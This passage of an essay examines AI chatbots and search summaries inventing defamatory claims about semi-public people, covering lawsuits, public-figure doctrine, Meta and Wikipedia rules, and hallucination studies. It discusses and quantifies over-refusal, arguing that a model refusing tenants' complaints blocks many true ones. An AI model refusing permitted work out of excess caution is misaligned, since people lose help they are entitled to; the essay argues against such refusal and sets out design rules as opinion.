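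Accounts differ on how the dispute ended. Panichi (2024), in *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case*, reported that OpenAI had settled and agreed to remove the false content, and that Hood's lawyer had confirmed this. In The Courier's *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*, Hood said he had dropped the case, largely because it would have cost tens of thousands of dollars he did not have. Both accounts can be true if he dropped his claim in return for the removal.

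Hood was better able to answer back than most councillors, since newspapers around the world reported his denial. But they reported it because of the accusation, and media access gained that way does not count under *Hutchinson*. Being a mayor didn't make a lawsuit affordable either.

### Wolf River Electric and two Munich publishers

The strongest allegations of actual damage come from a business, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric, which sued Google in March 2025. Its complaint, as summarised in Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, alleges that Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, invented a lawsuit by the state's attorney general against the company for deceptive practices and cited sources that did not support the claim. The company says customers then cancelled contracts, and it wants more than $100 million. In January 2026 a federal court sent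 the case back to the state courts, so no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

Ken Bensinger of the *New York Times* reported in *Who Pays When A.I. Is Wrong?* (2025) that the company's sales staff found out by asking customers why they had cancelled. A business can ask because its customers have signed something and left their phone numbers. The company could show those customers that no such lawsuit existed, but it had no way to correct the summary for people who read it and never called.

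Two medium-sized publishers in Munich got help faster. After Google's AI Overview linked them to scams, a regional court issued a temporary injunction against Google in mid-2026 (UTS, 2026). *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* explains that the court rejected the argument that users can check the summary, because the cited sources did not support the summary. Google faces fines of up to $285,000 if it repeats the claims, and plans to appeal. An injunction doesn't make up for lost customers, but it suits a small firm better than years of argument over damages.

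### Mark Walters

The American cases are more informative about status. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist for a firearms website, was researching a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT correctly summarised the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the full complaint, it first replied that it could not open documents. After he tried several more times, it produced a summary in which the foundation accused Mark Walters, described as its treasurer, of embezzlement. Walters was a radio host, and the lawsuit had nothing to do with embezzlement.

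Riehl sat on the foundation's board and knew of ChatGPT's habit of inventing things. Within 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false. Walters sued anyway, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out the court's three grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and what he already knew.
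- Walters had no evidence that OpenAI was even negligent, let alone that it acted with actual malice.
- Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage.

The court also classified Walters as at least a limited-purpose public figure on gun rights. He had chosen to comment on the subject, and his radio audience gave him a way to counter false statements. The order, as quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog, cites his own figure of 1.2 million listeners for each 15-minute segment.

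That classification made very little difference to the outcome. As a private figure, Walters would have had to prove negligence and would have failed on that too, and his admission about damage would have hurt his case just as much. His radio audience was also irrelevant to the harm. The only known reader of the claim was Riehl, who didn't believe it, and a denial on air would have introduced an accusation of embezzlement to more than a million people who had never heard it. The court treated access to an audience as a reason for the higher standard without asking whether that audience included anyone who had seen the claim.

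The ruling would be much more worrying for private people if other courts extended it. Goldman's blog points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, suits like this one can't succeed. It adds that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard that courts use to judge whether it was careful enough. But Tedone thinks the case is worth revisiting, partly for what it left unresolved. It doesn't settle what happens when a landlord or employer believes a chatbot's false claim about someone.

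### James Keene

Keene went to prison in the 1990s for a drug offence. While there, he worked for the FBI to get Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, to talk, a story dramatised in the Apple TV series *Black Bird*. In his suit against Google, Keene alleges that AI Overviews described him in May 2025 as serving life without parole, and later as having murdered three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the amended complaint he filed on 14 October. The complaint lists newer statements, including one from June 2026 that places him in prison in Butner, North Carolina. Hall is serving a life sentence there, so Google's system probably confused the two men.

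Keene says he complained to Google three times in the summer of 2025, and that the company privately apologised for an unknown error. He alleges that the false statements continued until late September 2026, and names people who saw them. Some of the statements are exaggerations rather than inventions, such as "former drug-dealing kingpin". His estimate of the damage isn't much use as evidence, since he asks for at least $2.5 million in one part of the complaint and what looks like $250 million in another.

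Mealey's' *Google* (2026) reports that Google argued its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking the summaries as fact. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed, finding that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. Bot Mutiny reports that the ruling treats Keene as a limited public figure who must prove actual malice. That classification could still change, because a court takes a complaint's facts as given at that stage. If the classification stands, Keene's complaints to Google will matter for the same reason as Starbuck's letters.

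Unlike Walters, Keene alleges that other people saw the claims. A series about him made his story famous, but it did not give him his own programme or a way to reach strangers who search for his name.

### The cases nobody hears about

*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) counts nine suits filed by American plaintiffs over allegedly defamatory AI output by mid-June 2026. More than a billion people use AI, so that number is far too small to show how often models defame someone. It mostly reflects how many people find out, can afford a lawyer and think a suit is worthwhile. Some people go to regulators instead. The Cross-Border Data Forum mentions at least five complaints about ChatGPT to the French authority, and one in Poland by a security researcher over invented biographical details.

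The known cases probably overrepresent people with some prominence, because they have more reason to ask a chatbot about themselves and more people to warn them. They also overrepresent dramatic falsehoods. Journalists will write about an invented child murder but not about an invented dismissal for poor timekeeping, which might lose someone a job just as surely. The cases can also overstate harm, because people who suffered none sometimes sue, as Walters did. These cases can't show how many private people lost work or friends over an answer they never saw. To estimate that, researchers would have to test models on a random sample of ordinary names and then find out who had really asked about those people.

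### Why partial prominence is dangerous

In the known errors, the true record connects the person with a crime, and the model got their part in it wrong. Hood's name appears in articles about bribery because he reported it, and Keene's appears beside a serial killer's because he helped the FBI. heise online mentions a journalist whom ChatGPT called a criminal after he had spent years reporting on trials. A president's record contains thousands of articles that would contradict such a mistake, but a semi-public person's may contain only six, all about the same scandal.

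AI summaries can also confuse people who share a name. In a case described by Quinn Emanuel, Microsoft's search summary joined two men's biographies with the word "however", so that one man appeared to have the other's prison sentence. The court sent the dispute to arbitration in October 2024, so it may never produce a public ruling.

A summary can also present an accusation as a proven fact. Sergii Grybniak, who sold crypto tokens, is suing Google and X over answers that said a federal court had held him responsible for fraud. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the court found only that he had failed to register the sale, and he settled the remaining claims without admitting anything. The regulator had accused him of fraud, so a reader who checked the answers would find something close to confirmation.

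Local officials, small creators and people with brief or faded fame share this thin record, but they face different limits when they answer back. A councillor has a title and perhaps a council press officer, but that officer's job is to speak for the council. A creator with 8,000 followers can answer at once, but only on one platform and only to people who already like them.

Someone who goes viral over a video may have been misidentified. In 2020 strangers on Twitter wrongly identified a Maryland cyclist as the man filmed attacking young people putting up posters about police violence. They relied on his public record in a fitness app and on a date the police had got wrong, Olivia Nuzzi reported in *New York* magazine. People threatened him and published his address before the police cleared him.

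A person can remain a public figure in law after their fame fades. In 1976 NBC broadcast a drama about the Scottsboro case, in which two white women in Alabama had falsely accused nine Black teenagers of rape in 1931. One of the women, Victoria Price Street, had lived in obscurity for decades, and the network thought she was dead. In *Street v. National Broadcasting Co.* (1981), a federal appeals court still treated her as a public figure for that controversy. The ruling is sensible for history, because a grave injustice still matters after the people involved leave public life. But it doesn't establish whether she could have answered a national broadcast, and it would be a poor reason for a model to guess about her later life.

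### Involuntary public figures

In *Gertz*, the Supreme Court expected involuntary public figures to be exceedingly rare, but lower courts have used the category more often than that suggests. In *Dameron v. Washington Magazine* (1985), a federal appeals court applied it to an air traffic controller who had not sought a public role but was on duty when an airliner crashed into a mountain in 1974. A magazine later attributed the crash partly to controllers, and he lost his defamation suit because he could not show actual malice.

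In *Wells v. Liddy* (1999), another appeals court applied a stricter test and found that a former secretary at the Democratic Party's Watergate offices was not an involuntary public figure. The test required that the person be central to a significant controversy and have acted in a way that made publicity foreseeable.

Strasser's *A Family Affair* (2013) argues that lower courts have applied the public-figure category too broadly. He distinguishes people who came to attention while doing their jobs from those who did so through their relatives, and objects that courts have sometimes treated people as public figures merely because of a family connection. He blames the Supreme Court, which has not settled on a clear method for identifying public figures or applied its own criteria consistently, and wants it to explain when and why the status applies.

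Strasser's account of the doctrine shows why the category is awkward. Neither reason in *Gertz* applies to the air traffic controller. He had not accepted any risk of publicity, and any access he had to reporters came from the crash. The remaining justification is that the public needs to discuss the crash, but *Gertz* rejected a test based on topic.

Strasser also observes that the doubts in *Rosenbloom* about public figures' access to the media could support opposite rules. If a public figure can't reply any better than a private person, courts could require both to prove actual malice whenever the topic is public, or stop requiring public figures to prove it.

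A developer has little reason to copy this category. If a user needs to name the controller in an account of the crash, the model should treat claims that go beyond the investigators' findings as carefully as it would treat claims about any private person.

### Effects on work, safety and speech

The best experiments on accusations and work concern job applications. For *Two Studies of Legal Stigma* (1962), Richard Schwartz and Jerome Skolnick had an employment agent show 100 employers a file on a man looking for unskilled hotel work. The file had four versions, which differed only in what they said about a criminal record, and 25 employers saw each one.

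| What the file said | Employers interested, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a criminal record | 9 |
| Acquitted of assault, with a judge's letter confirming it | 6 |
| Acquitted of assault, no letter | 3 |
| Convicted of assault | 1 |

The letter is about as good a rebuttal as anyone could have, and it reached every employer who read the accusation. It seems to have recovered about half of the interest lost because of the acquittal, though the groups are so small that the differences between neighbouring rows could be chance.

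A later, larger experiment tested a less serious accusation and found a smaller effect. For *The Edge of Stigma* (2014), Christopher Uggen and colleagues sent matched pairs of young men to apply for 300 entry-level jobs. One man in each pair reported an arrest for disorderly conduct that had not led to a conviction. Employers called him back about 4 percentage points less often than the other. A false claim of embezzlement would presumably do more damage, particularly to an accountant.

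Schwartz and Skolnick's other study found hardly any damage. They interviewed 58 doctors whom patients had sued for malpractice, and 52 reported no harm to their practice. The doctors may have missed some harm, since they may not know which patients stayed away. But colleagues also kept referring patients to them, and such suits were expected in their profession. Few of the doctors were famous, so fame is evidently not the only thing that protects a reputation.

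Teachers and carers are less fortunate. *The Impact of Being Wrongly Accused of Abuse in Occupations of Trust* (2016), by Carolyn Hoyle, Naomi-Ellen Speechley and Ros Burnett, reports on 30 people who said they had been wrongly accused. They described lost careers, depression and strained families, and for some the effects lasted long after the authorities had dropped the case. People who recovered quickly were less likely to take part, so the study shows how bad the consequences can be but doesn't measure how common they are.

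Evidence on safety comes from surveys about abuse, which includes threats and insults as well as false claims. The Brennan Center for Justice surveyed more than 1,350 American local officeholders for *Intimidation of State and Local Officeholders* (2024). About 18% had experienced threats or attacks in the previous year and a half, and 52% had experienced threats, attacks, insults or harassment. Bianca Nogrady of *Nature* (2021) surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19, and 15% had received death threats. Those who were attacked most often were the most likely to say they had become much less willing to give interviews. The scientists chose whether to answer, which probably raised the figures.

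People with small audiences face similar trouble. Kurt Thomas and colleagues (2022) surveyed 135 online creators, and nearly all recalled at least one incident of hate or harassment. About a third faced attacks regularly, and some responded by censoring themselves or leaving a platform. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey of 4,248 American adults, 27% said they had decided not to post something after seeing other people harassed. An accusation can therefore discourage people it never mentioned from speaking up, including those who might have defended its subject.

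None of these surveys measures false accusations separately, let alone AI-generated ones. But they do suggest that councillors and creators who have public accounts may not be able to use them safely.

### The cost of protecting them

Most people's complaints are about someone only slightly more powerful than they are, such as a landlord with four flats or the owner of the café where they work. Landlords and employers like these are semi-public at most. A rule that treated every claim about them as dangerous would protect them from complaints by their tenants and staff.

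In 2009 a Chicago tenant with about 20 followers on Twitter complained that her landlord, Horizon Realty, thought it was fine to sleep in a mouldy flat. The company sued her for $50,000. A judge dismissed the suit, but by then she had needed a lawyer to defend a single joke. Horizon was not well known either, so a model that considered only the company's fame would have missed that the tenant was the weaker side.

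Suppose 100 tenants ask a model to write up serious complaints about small landlords, and 90 of the complaints are true. A model that refuses them all stops ten false accusations and blocks 90 true ones. Refusing is worthwhile only if a false accusation does, on average, more than nine times as much harm as a true complaint does good. If the model instead asks each tenant what they saw, it might stop six of the false accusations and lose five of the true ones. Nobody knows the real proportions, but asking is better than refusing for a wide range of them.

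The model must not require documents before it helps. A landlord has the lease, the inspection report and perhaps a lawyer, while the tenant may have only a memory of what the landlord said. First-hand testimony is evidence, and the model can write it without softening it and can name the landlord. It should be more careful when the tenant's claims go beyond what they could know. "He ignored my messages about the mould for five months" needs no further support, but "he bribes the inspectors" does, unless the tenant can say how they found out.

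The same approach works for a cleaner who says a café owner withheld her wages, or a resident who says a councillor shouted at him during a meeting. It gives the owner and the councillor some protection against made-up claims, without requiring the cleaner or the resident to be better known or better documented than the person they criticise.

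## Whether a model can tell who is able to reply

A rule that gives a café owner more protection than a prime minister works only if the model can tell which of them it is writing about. In most conversations, the model has a name, the user's description of the person and perhaps a web search. From these it must first identify who the user means, because a mistake there will usually make its other judgments wrong. It must then work out how prominent the person is, whether that prominence has lasted, whether it relates to the topic of the request, and how the person could reply.

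### From a name to a means of reply

If a user asks about a schoolteacher who shares a name with a famous footballer and gives only the name, the model will probably treat the request as being about the footballer. It might then apply the looser rule, or put the footballer's tax troubles into a post about the teacher. The model can avoid this by asking which person the user means.

Finding out whether a person exists at all is harder. In June 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled on a sexualised deepfake of a woman who was not a public figure. According to the Board's *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes*, Meta said it had no indication that she was "a real person" because she had not reported the video. A model writing a crime story about a named teacher has even less evidence, since it has no video to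 examine.

A model's estimate of how prominent someone is depends on the sources it uses. A cook with two million followers in Indonesia may hardly appear in English-language sources, and the headteacher of a small island's only school may not appear in them at all. A count of mentions in those sources would class both as private. Yet if they were accused of something, the cook could reply to a huge audience, and the headteacher could probably reach every islander who had heard the accusation.

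Information about prominence also goes out of date. Training data has a cutoff date, so a model may treat a newly elected minister as an unknown and a defeated one as still in office. Old articles stay online, so someone who was famous for a month in 2014 can still look famous. A search helps a good deal, because parliaments and councils list their current members.

It is usually easier to tell which topic a person's public role covers. For example, a surgeon who leads a campaign against a new bypass road has joined a public controversy about the road, but not about her operations.

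A rule based on how well someone can answer back depends most on the person's means of reply, and the model has the least information about that. It can look up a follower count, but not how many of those followers will read the accusation or whether the person's last public reply brought threats. Some people with public jobs can't answer freely. A surgeon isn't allowed to reveal a patient's medical details to rebut the patient's complaint, and a police officer may need permission to talk to reporters.

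Users can also misdescribe the subject. A tenant may sincerely say that a landlord with four flats owns half the town. Someone who wants a vicious piece about a former girlfriend may call her a well-known influencer because they have learned that this gets a harsher text. The model can often check whether somebody holds an office or has a large channel. It usually can't check whether they are rich, feared or well connected, so a user's word on those points should not be enough to loosen a rule about serious accusations.

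### How Facebook identified public figures

Facebook has had to sort people on a huge scale since about 2009, when anti-bullying campaigners pressed it to protect children better. *Facebook v. Sullivan* (Kadri and Klonick 2019) reconstructs this history from internal documents and interviews with current and former staff. Academic definitions of bullying usually require a stronger person to abuse a weaker one over time. Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's rules, told Kadri and Klonick that moderators could not see a difference in power from a post, and often not from the two people's profiles either. Comparing two people's ability to reply would present the same difficulty.

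Facebook therefore stopped trying to measure power. It removed posts that private people reported as bullying them and left up posts about public figures. Moderators searched for the person's name in Google News and counted anyone who appeared there as a public figure. The test was fast and fairly consistent. Kadri and Klonick point out that Facebook's staff never gave the ability to reply as a reason for treating the two groups differently, perhaps because answering a bully does little good.

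The test made mistakes in both directions. It missed people who were powerful only within a small community, which let them get criticism removed. It also caught people who had done nothing to seek attention. In 2014 a Twitter user posted a photograph of a young man called Alex bagging shopping at a Target store. Alex soon gained more than 250,000 followers, appeared on a talk show and received death threats. He could reach a large audience, but a news search could not show that he had gained it by accident or how long he would keep it.

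The test could also be circular. Jud Hoffman, a former policy manager, said the news result that made someone a public figure sometimes came from Facebook itself. The law professor Enrique Armijo suggested ignoring stories only about the bullying the person complained of. His suggestion resembles the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Hutchinson*. A model with web search needs the same precaution.

Facebook later added other tests. By the time of its policy proposal *Definition of Public Figures* (2020), the category included politicians, candidates, people who wrote or spoke for news organisations, anyone with at least 100,000 followers, and anyone named in the headline, subheading or preview of five news items within two years. Facebook admitted in the proposal that there was "no documented rationale" for the figure of 100,000 and recommended a million instead. Under that change, a creator with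 300,000 followers could stop counting as a public figure without losing any followers. Kadri and Klonick also object to time limits on news coverage, since Facebook might remove important criticism of someone merely because they had been out of the news.

### Meta's categories today

Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy now defines public figures as state and national officials, candidates for those offices, people with more than a million followers and people who receive substantial news coverage. A middle category, limited scope public figures, covers people known mainly for activism or journalism and people who became famous involuntarily. In October 2021, NDTV reported Meta's decision to give activists and journalists more protection. In a case the Oversight Board decided in 2023, Meta put an injured activist in the middle category, which gave her more protection against jokes about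 her injuries than a full public figure would have had.

People can disagree about these categories even when they have weeks to decide. In the Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* of April 2025, a majority of the Board, but not every member, agreed with Meta that a transgender athlete under 18 was a "voluntary public figure".

Meta's rules protect private adults more than public ones, but for some of that protection, private adults must report the post themselves. This spares Meta from guessing who someone is or whether they mind, but it only works if the person finds the post. In the June 2026 deepfake case, a friend of the woman reported the impersonation and Meta kept ignoring the report, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more to protect regular people from sexualized deepfakes*. The Board wants users to be able to name friends and relatives who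 can report on their behalf. A model can't rely on reports when it decides what to write, because the person it is writing about is not in the conversation.

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a realistic fake video of a Labour councillor in Scotland appearing to excuse rapes by refugees. She reported it, but no human moderator reviewed it. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* explains that the company removes unwanted manipulated images of private adults but not of adult public figures.

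On 17 September 2026, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove a fake video of a UK councillor. In its decision, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the Board acknowledged that local politicians often lack the resources to respond effectively. It still agreed that the councillor was a public figure, with less protection against bullying than a private person. The majority wanted the video removed because it considered it hate speech against refugees. If the video had shown her promising to close a library, that reason would not have applied, and the video might well have stayed up with a label.

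Meta's published definition does not mention local councillors, so the councillor presumably qualified through news coverage or a rule that Meta has not published. The Ukrainian Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law argued in a comment on the Oversight Board's *Portal de comentários públicos* (2026) that a councillor may have no press office or legal team, and proposed separate tiers for senior and local officials. An AI developer could adopt that idea fairly easily, because the public office a person holds is one of the few relevant facts that a model can look up.

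Sorting people correctly doesn't help if the rule doesn't cover the type of harm. On the same day, the Board also overturned Meta's decision to leave up a fake video that showed a young volunteer for a women's health campaign giving health advice while eating junk food. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) says that the rule on manipulated imagery does not cover videos that misrepresent what someone did, so it would not have protected her even as a private person. The Board called Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*).

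### Wikipedia's rules for living people

Wikipedia's editors have more time than a moderator or a model and can argue about a case for days. Yet their policy on living people gives extra protection to anyone who is not well known, whether or not that person can reply. Editors should include only material relevant to what made the person notable and rely on high-quality sources. If the person is accused of a crime but has not been convicted, editors must seriously consider leaving the accusation out of every article.

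Another rule covers people known for one event. Editors should generally not write a biography of someone who meets all of these conditions:

- Reliable sources cover the person only in connection with that event.
- The person otherwise keeps a low profile and is likely to go on doing so.
- The event was not significant, or the person's part in it was minor or poorly documented.

John Hinckley Jr., who shot President Reagan, has his own Wikipedia article because the shooting was significant and his part in it was well documented, but someone who went viral for falling into a fountain would not get one. In a case like the second, a model could follow the same principle by describing the event and leaving out the rest of the person's life.

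Wikipedia does not relax its standard of evidence for famous people. Editors should leave out an allegation against a public figure unless several reliable sources have reported it, and should then present it as an allegation. The policy protects unknown people by further limiting what editors may include about them. Mistaking a private person for a public figure is less dangerous under this policy because the editor still has to find several sources for an allegation.

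### What models know about little-known people

A model could treat its own ignorance as a sign that someone is private. This works better for complete unknowns than for semi-public people. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in 2025, examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model declined to answer by default, but that internal signals for a familiar name switched this default off. The model could name Michael Jordan's sport but said it did not know who Michael Batkin was. When the researchers activated the signals for a familiar name, the model claimed quite consistently that Batkin played chess. They think a similar error can occur naturally when a model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. Councillors and people who once went viral are at particular risk of this error.

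Adam Kalai and colleagues give a statistical reason for such errors in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, also from 2025. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them from other facts. By their argument, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Facts about little-known people are especially likely to appear only once. Later training can make a model answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests score guessing above such answers.

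OpenAI's PersonQA test consists of questions on publicly available facts about people. In April 2025 the company reported that its o1 model gave false answers to 16% of them, o3 to 33% and o4-mini to 48%. It gave one overall figure for each model, so the results do not show how much a person's fame affected accuracy.

Tests that compare famous and obscure subjects mostly used older models. *FActScore* (Min et al., 2023) had models write biographies of people with Wikipedia articles. ChatGPT got 58% of its claims right, and Perplexity, which searched the web, got about 71%. Both did worse on people rarely mentioned online. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao et al., 2024) tested 15 models on 7,919 people, places and other subjects that users had asked chatbots about. The models made more errors about subjects without a Wikipedia page, which were roughly half the total, and adding a search step reduced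 errors only slightly.

Search results can also mislead a model. *When Not to Trust Language Models*, by Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023), tested GPT-3 on questions about subjects of varying popularity, with and without retrieved text. Adding the text corrected the model's answers to 17% of the questions but made its correct answers to another 10% wrong. The text helped most with obscure subjects.

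In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5's reasoning version made less than a fifth as many factual errors as its older model o3 on FActScore and two similar tests, with or without browsing. But everyone in FActScore has a Wikipedia article, so the improvement may not extend to people without one, such as most schoolteachers.

Web search can help a model judge who is able to reply. It is most useful for checking an office someone holds, a recent event or an unusual name, and much less useful for a common name. An empty result is ambiguous, because the person may be private or may run a town whose only newspaper has closed.

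### Counting the mistakes

Suppose users make 1,000 requests about real people, 700 about public people and 300 about private ones. A model that classifies 95% of each group correctly will treat a private person as public in 15 requests and a public person as private in 35.

The 15 errors do more total harm than the 35 if each is, on average, more than about 2.3 times as harmful. That is likely when the request contains a serious accusation. A post that falsely accuses a teacher of hitting a pupil may end the teacher's career, while an unnecessary question about a minister takes the user a minute to answer. But if the model refuses to write about the minister, the user may lose the chance to report real corruption, and the harms are much closer in size.

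The same reasoning shows how sure a model should be before it applies the looser rule. Let p be the probability that the subject is public, H the harm of treating a private person as public, and L the loss from treating a public person as private. The looser rule is better only if

(1 − p) × H < p × L, which means p > H / (H + L)

If H is ten times L, the model should be about 91% sure. If they are equal, anything over 50% is enough. A developer can make caution less harmful by reducing L, for example by having the model ask a question instead of refusing.

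A developer might also accept more errors of one kind to reduce the other. For example, a more cautious sorter might treat only 3 private people as public but 105 public people as private. It would make 108 errors instead of 50, but would do less harm overall if treating a private person as public is more than about 5.8 times as harmful as treating a public person as private.

The 95% figure doesn't show how unevenly the errors would probably be spread. A model will hardly ever misjudge a president or someone completely unknown. If all 50 errors concern 100 semi-public people, the model is right about only half of them, which is no better than a coin toss.

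Most of these errors would be harmless, though. A model doesn't need to sort anyone to summarise a minister's speech or write a birthday poem for a teacher. If one request in ten contains a serious accusation, only one or two of the 15 wrongly sorted private people would face one. The model should try to work out a person's status only when that would change what it writes.

### Fixed tiers, a sliding scale or a protective default

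Fixed tiers are the easiest design to explain and test, and users with similar requests usually get similar results. They work least well near the boundaries between tiers. Somebody with 1,010,000 followers is a public figure under Meta's rules, but may become a private person after losing 1% of those followers in a week.

A sliding scale avoids this by giving each person a score and requiring more evidence as the score falls. But the score depends on the information the model has, and a model might give the same councillor 35 in one conversation and 50 in the next. With a bribery accusation, the model can also only state the bribe as fact, present it as the user's account or leave it out, so a small change in the score either makes no difference or moves the model from one of these to another. The scale therefore still has the boundaries it was meant to remove, and users can't see where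 they are.

With a protective default, the model assumes that the subject can't easily reply, and relaxes the rule only when it finds evidence of a public role connected with the claim. This suits a model because it can often confirm that somebody is a minister but can hardly prove that somebody is obscure. Unclear cases then get the more careful treatment. When that care turns out to be unnecessary, it does less harm than the opposite mistake, as long as it means asking what the user saw and writing that up.

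The main objection is that this default also protects powerful people about whom little has been published. If a government has closed the independent newspapers, a search may find almost nothing about a corrupt police chief. The model should therefore accept a plausible description of his role when the user wants to criticise him or report what they witnessed. It should look for confirmation only of serious accusations that go beyond such criticism or eyewitness reports.

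A public role is also an imperfect sign that someone can reply, as the Scottish councillor's case shows. A developer could relax the default by different amounts for different offices. For a minister, the model might write a requested accusation about official conduct unless it had reason to doubt it. For a councillor, it might allow equally harsh criticism and satire about council business, but limit an accusation of bribery to what the user saw or can support.
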